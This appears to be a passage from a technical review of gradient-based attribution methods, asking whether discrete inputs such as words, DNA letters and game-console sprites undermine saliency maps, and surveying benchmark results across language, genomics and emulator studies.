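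The result does not rule out a weaker version of the idea, that the baseline should be an input the model has learned to treat as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this case for a diffusion language model, which learns to predict masked tokens at every position. It notes that models that generate text from left to right have no such baseline, because they never learned to treat a zero vector or padding as the absence of a word. Masking replaces a whole token, so training covers only the two ends of the path from the mask to the word, not the blends between them. The paper therefore goes too far when it describes the path as made up of states the model was trained on.

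Enguehard's own method, Sequential Integrated Gradients, moves one word at a time from the mask token to the actual word and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. It had the best log-odds in eight of the nine combinations with the mask baseline. But because completeness applies to each word separately, a word's score before rescaling equals the model's output for the full sentence minus its output with that word masked. This is occlusion, and apart from numerical error, the points along the path don't affect the score. In the example of h(a, b), the method would give each word the expected score of 1. Its success on deletion tests therefore isn't evidence about whether a model behaves sensibly between tokens.

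Later results do not settle which baseline or path is best. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four baselines on a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. The mask token was consistently the worst, though the differences were small. It had clearly helped Enguehard's RoBERTa models. They left out DIG because it had shown no consistent gain on RoBERTa. Sequential Integrated Gradients took about ten times as long as the ordinary method and improved only comprehensiveness, in texts of up to about ten tokens. This fits its equivalence to occlusion, which removes words one at a time. The comprehensiveness test removes 20 per cent of the tokens, which is only two in a ten-token text. In longer texts it removes many words together, and their joint effect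 can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, place points evenly along the straight line and look for a real word near each one. They report log-odds of −1.653 for DistilBERT on SST2, compared with −1.229 for DIG and −0.950 for Integrated Gradients. However, their method used the mask baseline, while their three scores for Integrated Gradients in this test are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. Some of the difference may therefore come from the baseline rather than the path. Enguehard's straight path with the mask baseline scored −1.96, better than either discretized method.

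Sinha Roy and Kundu also replicated DIG's gain only in part. DIG did worse than Integrated Gradients on the question-answering data set SQuAD, and on log-odds for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, where Sanyal and Ren had found a clear advantage for DIG. DIG's scores should add up to the change in output, but their median error was between 30 and 110 per cent, compared with between 15 and 31 per cent for Sinha Roy and Kundu's own method.

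Tests on newer language models cast doubt on whether averaging along a path helps at all. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families on predicting the last word of a passage and on translation from German. One of their methods, Semantic Scope, is gradient saliency with the L2 norm as each token's score. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. The plain gradient beat Integrated Gradients in seven of the twelve combinations of model and task. The gap was largest for the smallest Gemma model on last-word prediction, where the plain gradient scored −1.64, Integrated Gradients −0.69 and random deletion −0.42 (more negative is better). Integrated Gradients won in all four tests on Qwen models and in the translation test on the larger Gemma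 model.

So the gradient at a real token often identified tokens whose removal mattered, even though neither the tiny change it describes nor the zero vector used in the test can occur in real text. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer the behaviour of language models, ranked the methods differently, finding Integrated Gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. The better method seems to depend on the model and the task.

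### What models do between tokens

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) studied the empty space between word embeddings. They blended the embeddings of two words in varying proportions, inserted the result into a sentence and recorded the model's predictions. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 1, Gemma 2, Phi 3 and Mistral.

When Llama 3 was asked whether a blend of "apples" and "bananas" was red, its answer moved smoothly from yes to no as the share of bananas grew, but it always answered yes when asked whether the blend was a fruit. When asked to repeat the blended word, the models did not strongly favor any unrelated word, so the blend was not simply acting as some third token. Blends of "cats" and "dogs" likewise counted as animals, but the answer to whether they meowed depended on the proportions.

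The models did not always move directly from one answer to the other. For the most common colour of the blend, Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and, to some extent, Gemma 2 predicted green partway between red and yellow. To measure how often this kind of thing happened, Marro and colleagues asked 200 yes-or-no questions about 50 pairs of objects. They could use only the 59 per cent of cases in which both versions of a sentence had the same number of tokens. In 21 per cent of the usable cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 0.05 outside the range set by the two real words. The share was 10 per cent for Gemma 2 and 32 per cent for Llama 3.

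They also found a continuous way to make a word partly present, by reducing its weight in the model's attention calculation. When Llama 3 was asked to count the fruits in a sentence containing "apple" four times, its answer changed from four to three, two and then one as the weight of the repeated words fell.

### Does orderly behaviour rescue the gradient?

These experiments count against the strongest reading of Harbecke's argument. Text does not determine how a model behaves between tokens, but these models did not behave arbitrarily there. They behaved more like the first toy model, tanh(3e), than text alone requires. This is roughly Harbecke's exception, where local behaviour may carry information about more distant inputs.

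But an orderly path can still have an uninformative slope at its ends, as tanh(3e) does. Marro and colleagues divided the steepest slope on each path by the total range of the output, and the average was 6.2. With the distance between the two words set to 1, a steady change would give a value of 1, so the typical change was concentrated in part of the path. If a transition this steep follows a logistic curve centred halfway between the words, the slope at either word is only about 0.0001, even though swapping the words changes the output by almost 1. Marro and colleagues did not report the slopes at the real tokens, so their results do not show how often this happens.

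Because of these detours, the slope at the starting word can also have the wrong sign for the swap. For example, the output may rise at first on the way to the second word but end lower than it started. The experiments followed only lines between pairs of related words, but an embedding has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The L2 norm of the gradient measures the slope in the steepest direction across all of them, and that direction need not lead towards any word.

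A fairer use of the gradient would pick a particular replacement. If the current word has the embedding e and the replacement has e′, the predicted effect of the swap is

∇f(e) · (e′ − e)

where ∇f(e) is the gradient at the current word. Comparing this with the actual change, f(e′) − f(e), is one way to carry out the investigation that Harbecke asks for. For tanh(3e) and the swap from "excellent" to the neutral word, the prediction is −0.03 and the actual change is −0.995. Each comparison requires running the model on the altered text, which already gives the answer the gradient was meant to estimate. The check therefore saves work only if results from a sample of swaps carry over to the rest.

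## Word tokens: tests where the important words are known

Researchers can also test gradient scores on texts where they know which words should matter, based on human judgement, a planted rule or grammar. Discreteness could explain why gradients do worse on these tests than methods that delete or replace whole words. It is a poor explanation for large differences between scores computed from the same gradient, because those scores all describe how the model responds to the same inputs that no sequence of tokens can produce.

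### Deleting the words that seem not to matter

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) devised a test called input reduction. It scores each word by gradient times input, deletes the word with the lowest score, recalculates the scores for the shortened text, and repeats this for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. The remaining words should be the ones the prediction depends on. Feng and colleagues also explored several alternative deletions at each step to find the shortest possible texts.

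They used three data sets. In SQuAD, a model answers a question about a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image unchanged.

The remaining words were usually nonsense. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank from seven words to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The SNLI hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" shrank from seven words to "dancing". The average length after reduction was 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA.

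People could not match the models on the reduced texts. On SQuAD, their F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.6 on full questions to 31.7 on reduced ones. When Feng and colleagues asked people to choose between a reduced text and one with the same number of words deleted at random, people preferred each about half the time.

One of the two causes Feng and colleagues propose is overconfidence. The models were never trained to give low confidence on fragments. In one example, the paragraph says where two football teams practised, and the question asks where the Broncos did. "Broncos" had the lowest score, so it was removed first. This left the question without an answer, but the model's confidence barely changed. Feng and colleagues blame the model for this rather than the score, which was faithful because the model's prediction did not depend on the word.

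The other cause is second-order sensitivity, where a small change to the input can rearrange the importance scores while barely changing the prediction. In a question about a contest, deleting one other word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important. Those scores came from leave-one-out, a form of occlusion, so the instability appeared even though no gradient was computed.

The gaps between embeddings explain little of this. Feng and colleagues report that they removed the same words whether they chose them by gradient or by an exhaustive search that deleted each word to test its effect. They also lessened the problem without changing the data, by fine-tuning the models to be uncertain about reduced texts. After this fine-tuning, the average reduced question in SQuAD grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, accuracy on full questions stayed at about 78 per cent, and the Tesla question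 shrank to "spend Astor money on?". Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect.

Training data do matter here, but in a different way from Harbecke's argument about points that match no token. Anyone can type "did", but the model never learned to handle it as an input. Similarly for images, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that classifiers trained on a set of small photographs made confident predictions with 95 per cent of the image masked, when people could no longer make out anything relevant.

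### Planting a shortcut

Human judgement can show which words a person needs, but not which ones a model uses. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) gets around this by teaching models a rule that the researchers chose themselves. They took film reviews from SST2 and IMDB and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and inserted new tokens, such as #0 and #1, into copies of some of the texts. The planted tokens determined the label of each copy in one of three ways:

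- *Single token*: #0 means one label and #1 means the other.
- *Token in context*: #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

Adding these copies made each data set 20 per cent larger. To check that the models had learned the rule, the researchers tested them on texts that all contained a shortcut. The retrained models were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, while models trained only on the original data scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing. This is strong evidence that the planted tokens mattered most to the retrained models.

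Each attribution method then ranked the tokens in every text. Precision is the share of planted tokens among the top k, where k is the number planted. Rank is the position of the lowest-ranked planted token. If two tokens are planted and a method ranks them first and tenth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 10.

The researchers tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Averaged over the nine combinations of data set and shortcut, precision was:

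| Score | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, signed mean | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, best baseline | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The first two rows differ only in how they reduce the same gradient vector to one score. The signed mean averages the vector's coordinates. For BERT, precision was 0.98 with the L2 norm and 0.42 with the signed mean. On the Wikipedia comments, the average rank was between 1 and 2 with the norm and between 48 and 72 with the signed mean. The L1 norm, which adds up the coordinates' absolute values, did as well as the L2 norm on BERT.

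The signed mean can be close to zero even when the gradient is large, because positive and negative coordinates cancel out. A gradient of (3, −3) has a length of about 4.24 but a mean of zero. The mean reflects the effect of raising every coordinate of the embedding by the same amount, and there is no reason for a word to lie in that direction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used averages of this kind and identified single planted tokens in SST2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time, which *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* attributes to that choice.

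Integrated Gradients also depended heavily on its settings. For BERT, its average precision was 0.65 with the mask token as the baseline, 0.44 with a zero vector and 0.36 with padding. Explaining the predicted probability instead of the model's raw output reduced the mask-token score from 0.65 to 0.46. This change made almost no difference to the plain gradient because, as in logistic regression, it multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p), which is the same for every token. In Integrated Gradients, p changes along the path, so the gradients at some points get more weight than others.

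BERT's result with the L2 norm is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument from discreteness. The gradient at a token describes only inputs that can't occur, yet ranking tokens by its L2 norm put the planted ones at the top almost every time. The same method did much worse for the LSTM on the same texts, so the difference must come from the models. The researchers suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged.

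This test was easy in some respects, because the planted tokens fully determined the label, there were only two labels, and the L2 norm's lack of a sign did no harm. Each result came from a single training run.

### Nouns that decide the verb

The lack of a sign matters more when some words make a prediction more likely and others make it less likely. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tested this with subject-verb agreement. After "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular because its subject is "consultant". They called "consultant" the cue and "parents" the attractor, because a careless reader might make the verb agree with it. If the model predicts a singular verb, the highest-scoring cue should outrank the highest-scoring attractor. If it wrongly predicts a plural verb, the order should be reversed.

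Many factors besides grammatical number affect which verb a language model predicts. To exclude these, Ding and Koehn replaced the model's final layer with one trained to predict only singular or plural. They did the same for gender, using sentences that lead up to "he" or "she". Two of their data sets contained natural text (Penn Treebank for number and CoNLL for gender) and two contained sentences built from templates (Syneval and Winobias).

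The table gives the share of cases that passed for two of the three model types they trained. Random scores would pass about half the time. All the methods used the dot product with the embedding, so "plain gradient" here means gradient times input.

| Model and score | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
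| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Transformer, plain gradient | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The plain gradient did worse than both alternatives in every column. For the LSTM, it was below chance throughout, ranking the cue and attractor in the wrong order more than half the time.

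SmoothGrad's success is hard to reconcile with the discreteness claim. The noise it adds moves the embeddings to many points that match no token. If the model behaved arbitrarily at these points, averaging gradients over them would help only if the errors mostly cancelled out. The result suggests that the slope fluctuates around each token but the broader trend is informative. Discreteness may allow these fluctuations, because training on text doesn't penalise them. However, Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the slope also fluctuates for images, where the gaps between valid inputs are far smaller.

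In preliminary tests, Ding and Koehn found that the vector norm did much worse than the dot product, the reverse of the result for BERT with planted shortcuts. The different tasks may explain this. An attractor can strongly affect the prediction in the wrong direction, and a norm can't distinguish that from support because it has no sign. In the shortcut test, only the planted tokens mattered much, so a method could do well without a sign.

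Ding and Koehn also tested whether scores stayed the same when they should. Replacing "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy" leaves a sentence's grammar unchanged, so the scores before and after should be highly correlated. For the Transformer, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.55 with the plain gradient and between 0.60 and 0.78 with SmoothGrad. They also trained a smaller Transformer, with 4 layers instead of 16, to imitate the original. The correlation between the two models' scores was only 0.10 to 0.29 with the plain gradient and 0.57 to 0.69 with SmoothGrad. For the other types of model, SmoothGrad was often less consistent than the plain gradient, even where it did better on the grammar test.

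Using one layer fewer in the third type of model, a QRNN, raised its pass rate with Integrated Gradients from 80 to 98 per cent on Syneval and from 77 to 97 per cent on Winobias. The sentences and vocabulary were the same, which again points to the model as the cause.

However, the grammatical subject is not necessarily the word a model used. In a sentence beginning "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", the smaller Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb. All three methods gave "recovery" the highest score, although the subject is "fact". The model may have relied on the wrong noun, in which case the scores were faithful.

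### Recent tests on larger models

Recent tests use larger models than BERT and the LSTM, such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, whose public weights give researchers the access needed to compute gradients. These tests usually have no planted answer. Instead, they remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure the effect on the output, which is weaker evidence about which words a model uses.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, used a removal test like that of Liu and colleagues, based on the probability of the correct next token. They also did the opposite, keeping only the high-scoring tokens. Their total score subtracts the probability left after removal from the probability preserved by keeping, over a range of numbers of tokens, so higher is better. For Llama-3.1-8B, the totals were:

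| Score | Factual statements | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient was close to random and scored lower than Integrated Gradients in all six comparisons on Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-32B. But on SQuAD with Qwen3-4B it scored −22.33, far below the 1.11 for random scores. Integrated Gradients was not reliably good either. On Qwen2.5-32B it scored 9.10, slightly below random scores.

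Jantsch and colleagues invented the method in the last row of the table, so they had an interest in its success, but the comparison is still useful because their method closely resembles gradient times input. Both make one backward pass through the network and take a dot product with each token's embedding. They differ in the rules for passing the signal back through the network's nonlinear parts. On the same IMDb text, with the same embeddings, gradient times input scores 1.69 and their method scores 30.17. Much of the weakness of gradient times input on this test must therefore come from how the derivative passes through the model.

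Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, obtained a different ranking. They deleted tokens in steps of 5 per cent, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded how often the predicted label flipped. They included Value Zeroing, which is close to occlusion: it sets one token's representation to zero at a time and measures the effect. These are the averages over IMDb, SST2 and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages (higher is better):

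| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| Plain gradient | 0.246 | 0.259 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.245 | 0.252 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 |

On average, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients were about equal, and both were only a little better than random, but the results differed by task. On the film reviews, the plain gradient on Llama did slightly worse than random, and Value Zeroing did much better than both. On BoolQ, the plain gradient beat Value Zeroing for both models, by 0.296 to 0.249 on Llama and 0.306 to 0.258 on Mistral. If discreteness were the main problem, a method that removes tokens should have an advantage on all text, not just on reviews. Value Zeroing is also slow, taking about 45 seconds per IMDb review on Llama, compared with 0.6 seconds for the plain gradient.

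Huang and Chan also ran the opposite test, adding the highest-scoring tokens first and measuring how soon the original prediction returned. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Value Zeroing all clearly beat random scores, and the plain gradient did best on Mistral.

These results don't consistently favor either the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Jantsch and colleagues found Integrated Gradients better every time, Huang and Chan found little difference, and Liu and colleagues found the plain gradient better in seven of twelve cases. The disagreement may come partly from how the gradient is reduced to one score per token, a choice that mattered a lot in the tests with planted shortcuts. Liu and colleagues used the L2 norm, while Jantsch and colleagues label their version only "Gradient".

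The faithfulness measure can also distort the ranking. Huang and Chan examined a popular measure that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. A higher result is supposed to mean a more faithful method, but on IMDb with Llama, random scores got 0.132 and the plain gradient got 0.087. The random scores were larger on average, so the measure kept about 80 words per text for them and about 21 for the gradient. Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling every method's scores to keep the same expected number of tokens. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the corrected measure gave 0.603 for the plain gradient, 0.601 for Integrated Gradients, 0.593 for Value Zeroing and 0.510 for random scores.

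Discreteness does affect these tests in one way. Jantsch and colleagues and Huang and Chan replaced embeddings with zeros, and a zero vector is not a word. A low score may partly reflect how a model responds to an input absent from its training data. This affects every method compared, but it may favour those that also use zero vectors.

### When one word covers for another

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes how the attention calculation can make gradients misleading. Attention gives each token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 (softmax), and uses these weights to average the information the tokens carry. If two tokens carry the same information, either can make up for the loss of the other.

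Suppose two words each carry the value 1 and have an attention score of 5, while a third word carries the value 0 and has a score of 0. The output is

2e⁵ / (2e⁵ + 1) ≈ 0.997

The derivative with respect to either word's attention score is about 0.002, because raising one score mostly takes weight from the other word, which carries the same value. Removing one of the two words lowers the output by 0.003, while removing both lowers it by 0.997.

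Both the derivative and one-at-a-time occlusion therefore make two decisive words look irrelevant. The paper's fix is to flatten the attention weights during the backward pass only, which approximates the effect of changing several scores together. This doesn't change the text or the model's predictions. Like saturation, the problem doesn't require discrete inputs. A network that applied softmax attention to temperature readings could have it too.

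## DNA letters and a game emulator: two measured effects of discreteness

Tests on text rarely isolate the effect of gaps between valid inputs, because saturation, the choice of score and the model itself also affect the results. The effect is easier to isolate in DNA, which has only four letters (A, C, G and T) that models usually read as one-hot vectors. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) identifies a part of the gradient that is arbitrary because DNA letters are discrete, and gives a simple way to remove it.

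### Why part of the gradient is arbitrary

The one-hot vector for A is (1, 0, 0, 0), and for C it is (0, 1, 0, 0). The points whose four entries are non-negative and sum to 1 form a *simplex*, with the real letters at its corners. With three letters, the simplex would be a triangle in three-dimensional space.

Every DNA sequence lies on the simplex, so no training example shows the model what to do when the entries sum to more or less than 1. Suppose we add this term to a model, where a, c, g and t are the four entries at one position:

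0.7 × (a + c + g + t − 1)

The term is zero for every real sequence, so the predictions stay the same, but all four derivatives at that position rise by 0.7. A network can acquire a similar term by chance, and test data won't reveal it because test sequences also lie on the simplex.

The correction removes the part of the gradient that points away from the simplex. That direction changes all four entries equally, and the vector of length 1 along it is n = (½, ½, ½, ½). If G is the gradient at one position, the corrected gradient is

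G − (G · n)n

G · n is half the sum of the four derivatives, and multiplying by n halves it again, which gives their mean. The correction therefore subtracts this mean from each derivative, and takes one line of code.

For example, suppose the letter present is A and the gradient is (0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7). The mean is 0.7.

| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
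| Corrected gradient | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated effect of replacing A with this letter | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Replacing A with C lowers the first entry by 1 and raises the second by 1, so the estimated effect is the derivative for C minus the derivative for A. With the raw gradient this is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and with the corrected gradient it is −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4. Subtracting the same number from both derivatives doesn't change their difference, so the arbitrary part of the gradient doesn't affect comparisons between letters.

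It does distort methods that use a single component, such as gradient times input. Multiplying by a one-hot vector leaves only the derivative for the letter present, which is 0.9 here. A position with the gradient (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) would also score 0.9, although by the same estimate changing the letter there would have no effect. The correction reduces the two scores to 0.2 and 0. Majdandzic and colleagues likewise found the largest corrections where the four scores at a position were all positive or all negative.

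In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study the same ambiguity in the parameters of models that predict a property of a DNA or protein sequence. They use the physics term *gauge freedom* for a parameter change that leaves every prediction the same. In an additive model, where each letter makes a separate contribution, we can add a constant to the parameters of all the letters at one position and subtract it from the model's constant term. They show three versions of a model of how strongly a bacterial protein binds to DNA. Individual parameters vary between the versions, but the differences between letters at a position stay the same. In one version, the parameters at each position sum to zero, like the corrected gradient in the table. In another, each letter's parameter is relative to a reference sequence, as in the table's bottom row.

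The raw gradient is still faithful as Potyka and colleagues define the word. *Representable but Unlearned* (Khodagholi and Yousefi, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from being *training-supported*, which means that training constrains the dependence. The part of the gradient that points off the simplex is faithful, but the training data don't constrain it.

### Testing the correction

Majdandzic and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters and planted motifs in them, so that they would know which letters mattered. A motif is a short pattern that a particular protein binds to. Each positive sequence contained three to five motifs from a pool of ten, belonging to five proteins. Negative sequences drew their motifs from a pool that included 100 background motifs. They could also contain some of the positive class's motifs, but were unlikely to combine them in a similar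 way. The researchers trained four convolutional networks to tell the two classes apart, each from 50 random initialisations.

The researchers applied the correction to plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients (Integrated Gradients averaged over several baselines, here shuffled copies of the sequence). The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the planted motifs, an improvement they describe as substantial.

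However, one of their three measures, cosine similarity, was bound to improve. It compares the directions of two vectors. The researchers had subtracted 0.25 from each letter's true probability, so the true scores at every position sum to zero. Removing the mean from the gradient therefore shortens it without changing its dot product with the true scores, and this raises any positive similarity. In the example above, if A is the only correct letter, the true scores are (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). The similarity rises from 0.16 to 0.82, although the estimated effect of every swap stays the same.

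The other two measures are better evidence because subtracting the mean could make them better or worse. They use gradient times input and test how well the scores separate motif positions from the rest. The correction improved these measures too. It improved the scores of real motif letters and reduced false scores in the background at positions where the gradient pointed far off the simplex.

The angle between the gradient and the simplex shows how much of the gradient is arbitrary. At 45 degrees, the part pointing off the simplex is as long as the part along it. In the example above, the angle is about 79 degrees. The table compares the shares Majdandzic and colleagues measured with the shares expected if gradients pointed in random directions in four-dimensional space.

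| Angle from the simplex | Share of positions measured | Share expected from random directions |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30° | about 20–40% | 39% |
| More than 45° | about 10–20% | 18% |
| More than 60° | about 5–15% | 6% |

Majdandzic and colleagues observe that the angles were mostly centred on zero, and conclude that the learned function largely aligns with the simplex. But a random gradient would also usually be closer to the simplex than to the perpendicular, because three of the four dimensions lie along the simplex. These shares therefore give little sign that training suppressed the arbitrary part of the gradient.

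Real data have no planted answer, so for experiments that record where a protein binds to DNA (ChIP-seq), the researchers trained 50 slightly different networks and used their average gradient map as a substitute for the truth. The correction moved individual maps closer to the average, especially at positions with large angles. This supports the idea that the removed part is arbitrary, since it varied between networks and partly cancelled out in the average. It is weaker evidence that the corrected maps are right, because averaging doesn't remove errors that all 50 networks share.

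The correction also produced cleaner-looking motifs for networks that predict how strongly DNA switches genes on and which regions of DNA are accessible in different cells. But the researchers chose the displayed examples partly because they had large angles and looked convincing after correction, so they may not be typical.

The amount of noise also depended on the random starting weights. Larger weights produced gradients that pointed further off the simplex, in networks trained on both artificial and real data. Discreteness allows arbitrary behaviour off the simplex, but the starting weights affect how much of it occurs. Majdandzic and colleagues suggest also using the correction during training to discourage this behaviour.

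### What the correction leaves behind

Majdandzic and colleagues warn that their correction is not a "magic bullet" and removes no other kind of noise. It also leaves some effects of discreteness in place. Real letters occupy only the corners of the simplex, so a point halfway between A and C is on the simplex but isn't a DNA letter. The corrected gradient still describes only a tiny step from one corner towards another, and the model's output may not change linearly over the full distance.

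Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of swapping one DNA letter for another. The direct method replaces every letter with each of the other three and runs the model each time. For ten sequences of 20,000 letters, this took 6,127 seconds, compared with 0.75 seconds for an estimate from the gradient. They estimated the effect of each swap by subtracting one derivative from another, as in the bottom row of the first table. They then converted these estimates into importance scores by subtracting the mean at each position, and so derived the same correction in a different way.

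The network predicted how accessible regions of DNA are in 81 types of mouse immune cell. It was tested on 9,158 regions from a chromosome left out of training. With the arbitrary part of the gradient removed, the estimated effects of swapping DNA letters had an average correlation of 0.7 with the actual effects. The raw gradient consistently did worse. A correlation of 0.7 still leaves about half the variation in actual effects unexplained.

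How much was left depended on the network and its training, although the DNA was the same. Using ReLU units throughout lowered the correlation to 0.61 without reducing predictive accuracy. Training with a different algorithm, AdamW, raised it to 0.82 but made predictions worse. As the standard network trained, the correlation peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the data and fell to 0.71 after eleven, when the network predicted unseen regions best. Sasse and colleagues suggest that the network first learned simple additive effects and later learned interactions between letters, which a straight-line approximation can't capture.

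They also retrained the network from four different starting points. The actual swap effects in two of these networks had an average correlation of only 0.58. Those effects are measured using only valid sequences and no gradient, so the networks disagreed because they had learned different things, not because of gaps between inputs or errors in the derivative.

Subtracting the mean can also fail when a letter never occurs at a position in the training data. Suppose T never occurs at the position in the first table, and its derivative happens to be 4.7 instead of 0.7. The mean becomes 1.7 and the corrected gradient becomes (−0.8, −1.2, −1.0, 3.0). The score for A changes from 0.2 to −0.8 because of a letter that never occurred there in training. The comparison between A and C is still sound, but any estimate involving T is arbitrary.

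In *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, Valencia and Hendrix (2023) also estimate the effect of a swap in RNA from the difference between two derivatives, but warn that saturation can make the estimate inaccurate. They developed a version of Integrated Gradients that follows a path towards a chosen mutation instead.

*Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (2025) planted artificial genetic variants with known effects in data from UK Biobank, a large health database, and trained networks to predict people's height. Every attribution method found all the variants with additive effects, where each copy of the variant adds the same amount. But at strict thresholds, gradient methods without smoothing found few of the recessive variants, which have an effect only in people with two copies, so going from no copies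 to one changes nothing. Smoothed versions found many more. A person has zero, one or two copies of either kind of variant, so discreteness alone can't explain why the gradient worked for additive variants and failed for recessive ones.

The correction should also apply to proteins, with a mean over 20 amino acids instead of four letters, though Majdandzic and colleagues tested it only on DNA. For text, it would subtract the vocabulary's average embedding from a word's embedding before taking the dot product with the gradient.

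### A joystick with a gradient of zero

Discreteness can also make a gradient vanish. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026, *A Differentiable Atari VCS*) rebuilt the Atari 2600 games console as software that gradients can flow through. They chose a console because people know exactly how it works, which makes it possible to check an explanation against the truth. They built two versions, and both matched an established emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on all 64 games tested.

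In *Space Invaders*, pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon right. The cannon is a sprite, a small image that the console draws at a whole-number column of the screen. A tiny change in the joystick signal doesn't change the column, so no pixel changes and the derivative is exactly zero. A plain gradient map would be blank, as if the joystick had no effect on the screen.

The gradient vanishes when the console uses a number to choose a location. Storing values as whole numbers is not enough to cause this. The console also stores colours as whole numbers, but it copies them to the screen, so a gradient passes through.

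Maier and colleagues fixed this by letting the sprite sit between columns when they compute the gradient. If a sprite one pixel wide with brightness 1 moves a tenth of a column to the right from column 50, column 50 gets brightness 0.9 and column 51 gets 0.1. The derivatives are therefore −1 and +1, the same as the changes in brightness when the sprite moves a whole column. If the sprite is three uniform pixels wide, only the pixels at its edges change.

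The repaired map highlighted the moving edges of the cannon. All of the gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon, while the plain gradient was zero everywhere. The researchers also asked which joystick direction would move the cannon right. The repaired gradient correctly gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and zero for up and down.

These scores come from one scene in one game, and Maier and colleagues present them as a proof of concept. They explained the console itself, not a trained player, and did not rank attribution methods. They call the repaired gradient a surrogate because it is the slope of a smooth substitute for the real step. Its size can depend on the substitute. For another discrete step, a yes-or-no branch in the program, they tried smooth curves with steepness 2, 6 and 20. Steepness 6 gave the strongest gradient, and the other two gave 53 and 15 per cent of its peak.

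The discrete step here lies inside the function, so a continuous input would not help. If the joystick were a continuous lever and the console rounded its position to a column, the gradient would still be zero almost everywhere. The theorems of Potyka and colleagues don't cover this case because they require a differentiable model as well as continuous data. Image classifiers and language models rarely contain such steps after the input layer, because ordinary training needs nonzero gradients. The joystick result therefore can't explain why their saliency maps are noisy.

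## Images altered by a few grey levels

Harbecke treats images as continuous because the steps between pixel values are so small, while Potyka and colleagues treat images as discrete. Which description is more useful depends on how a network behaves between one pixel value and the next.

### How coarse the grid is

Neighbouring grey levels are 1/255 of the range apart, and people can't see a change of one level.

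Masking a pixel by changing its value from 180 to zero is a much larger change than a few grey levels. A derivative can accurately predict the effect of a one-level change and still be inaccurate for a 180-level change, so a poor result on a masking test is not evidence that the grey levels are spaced too coarsely.

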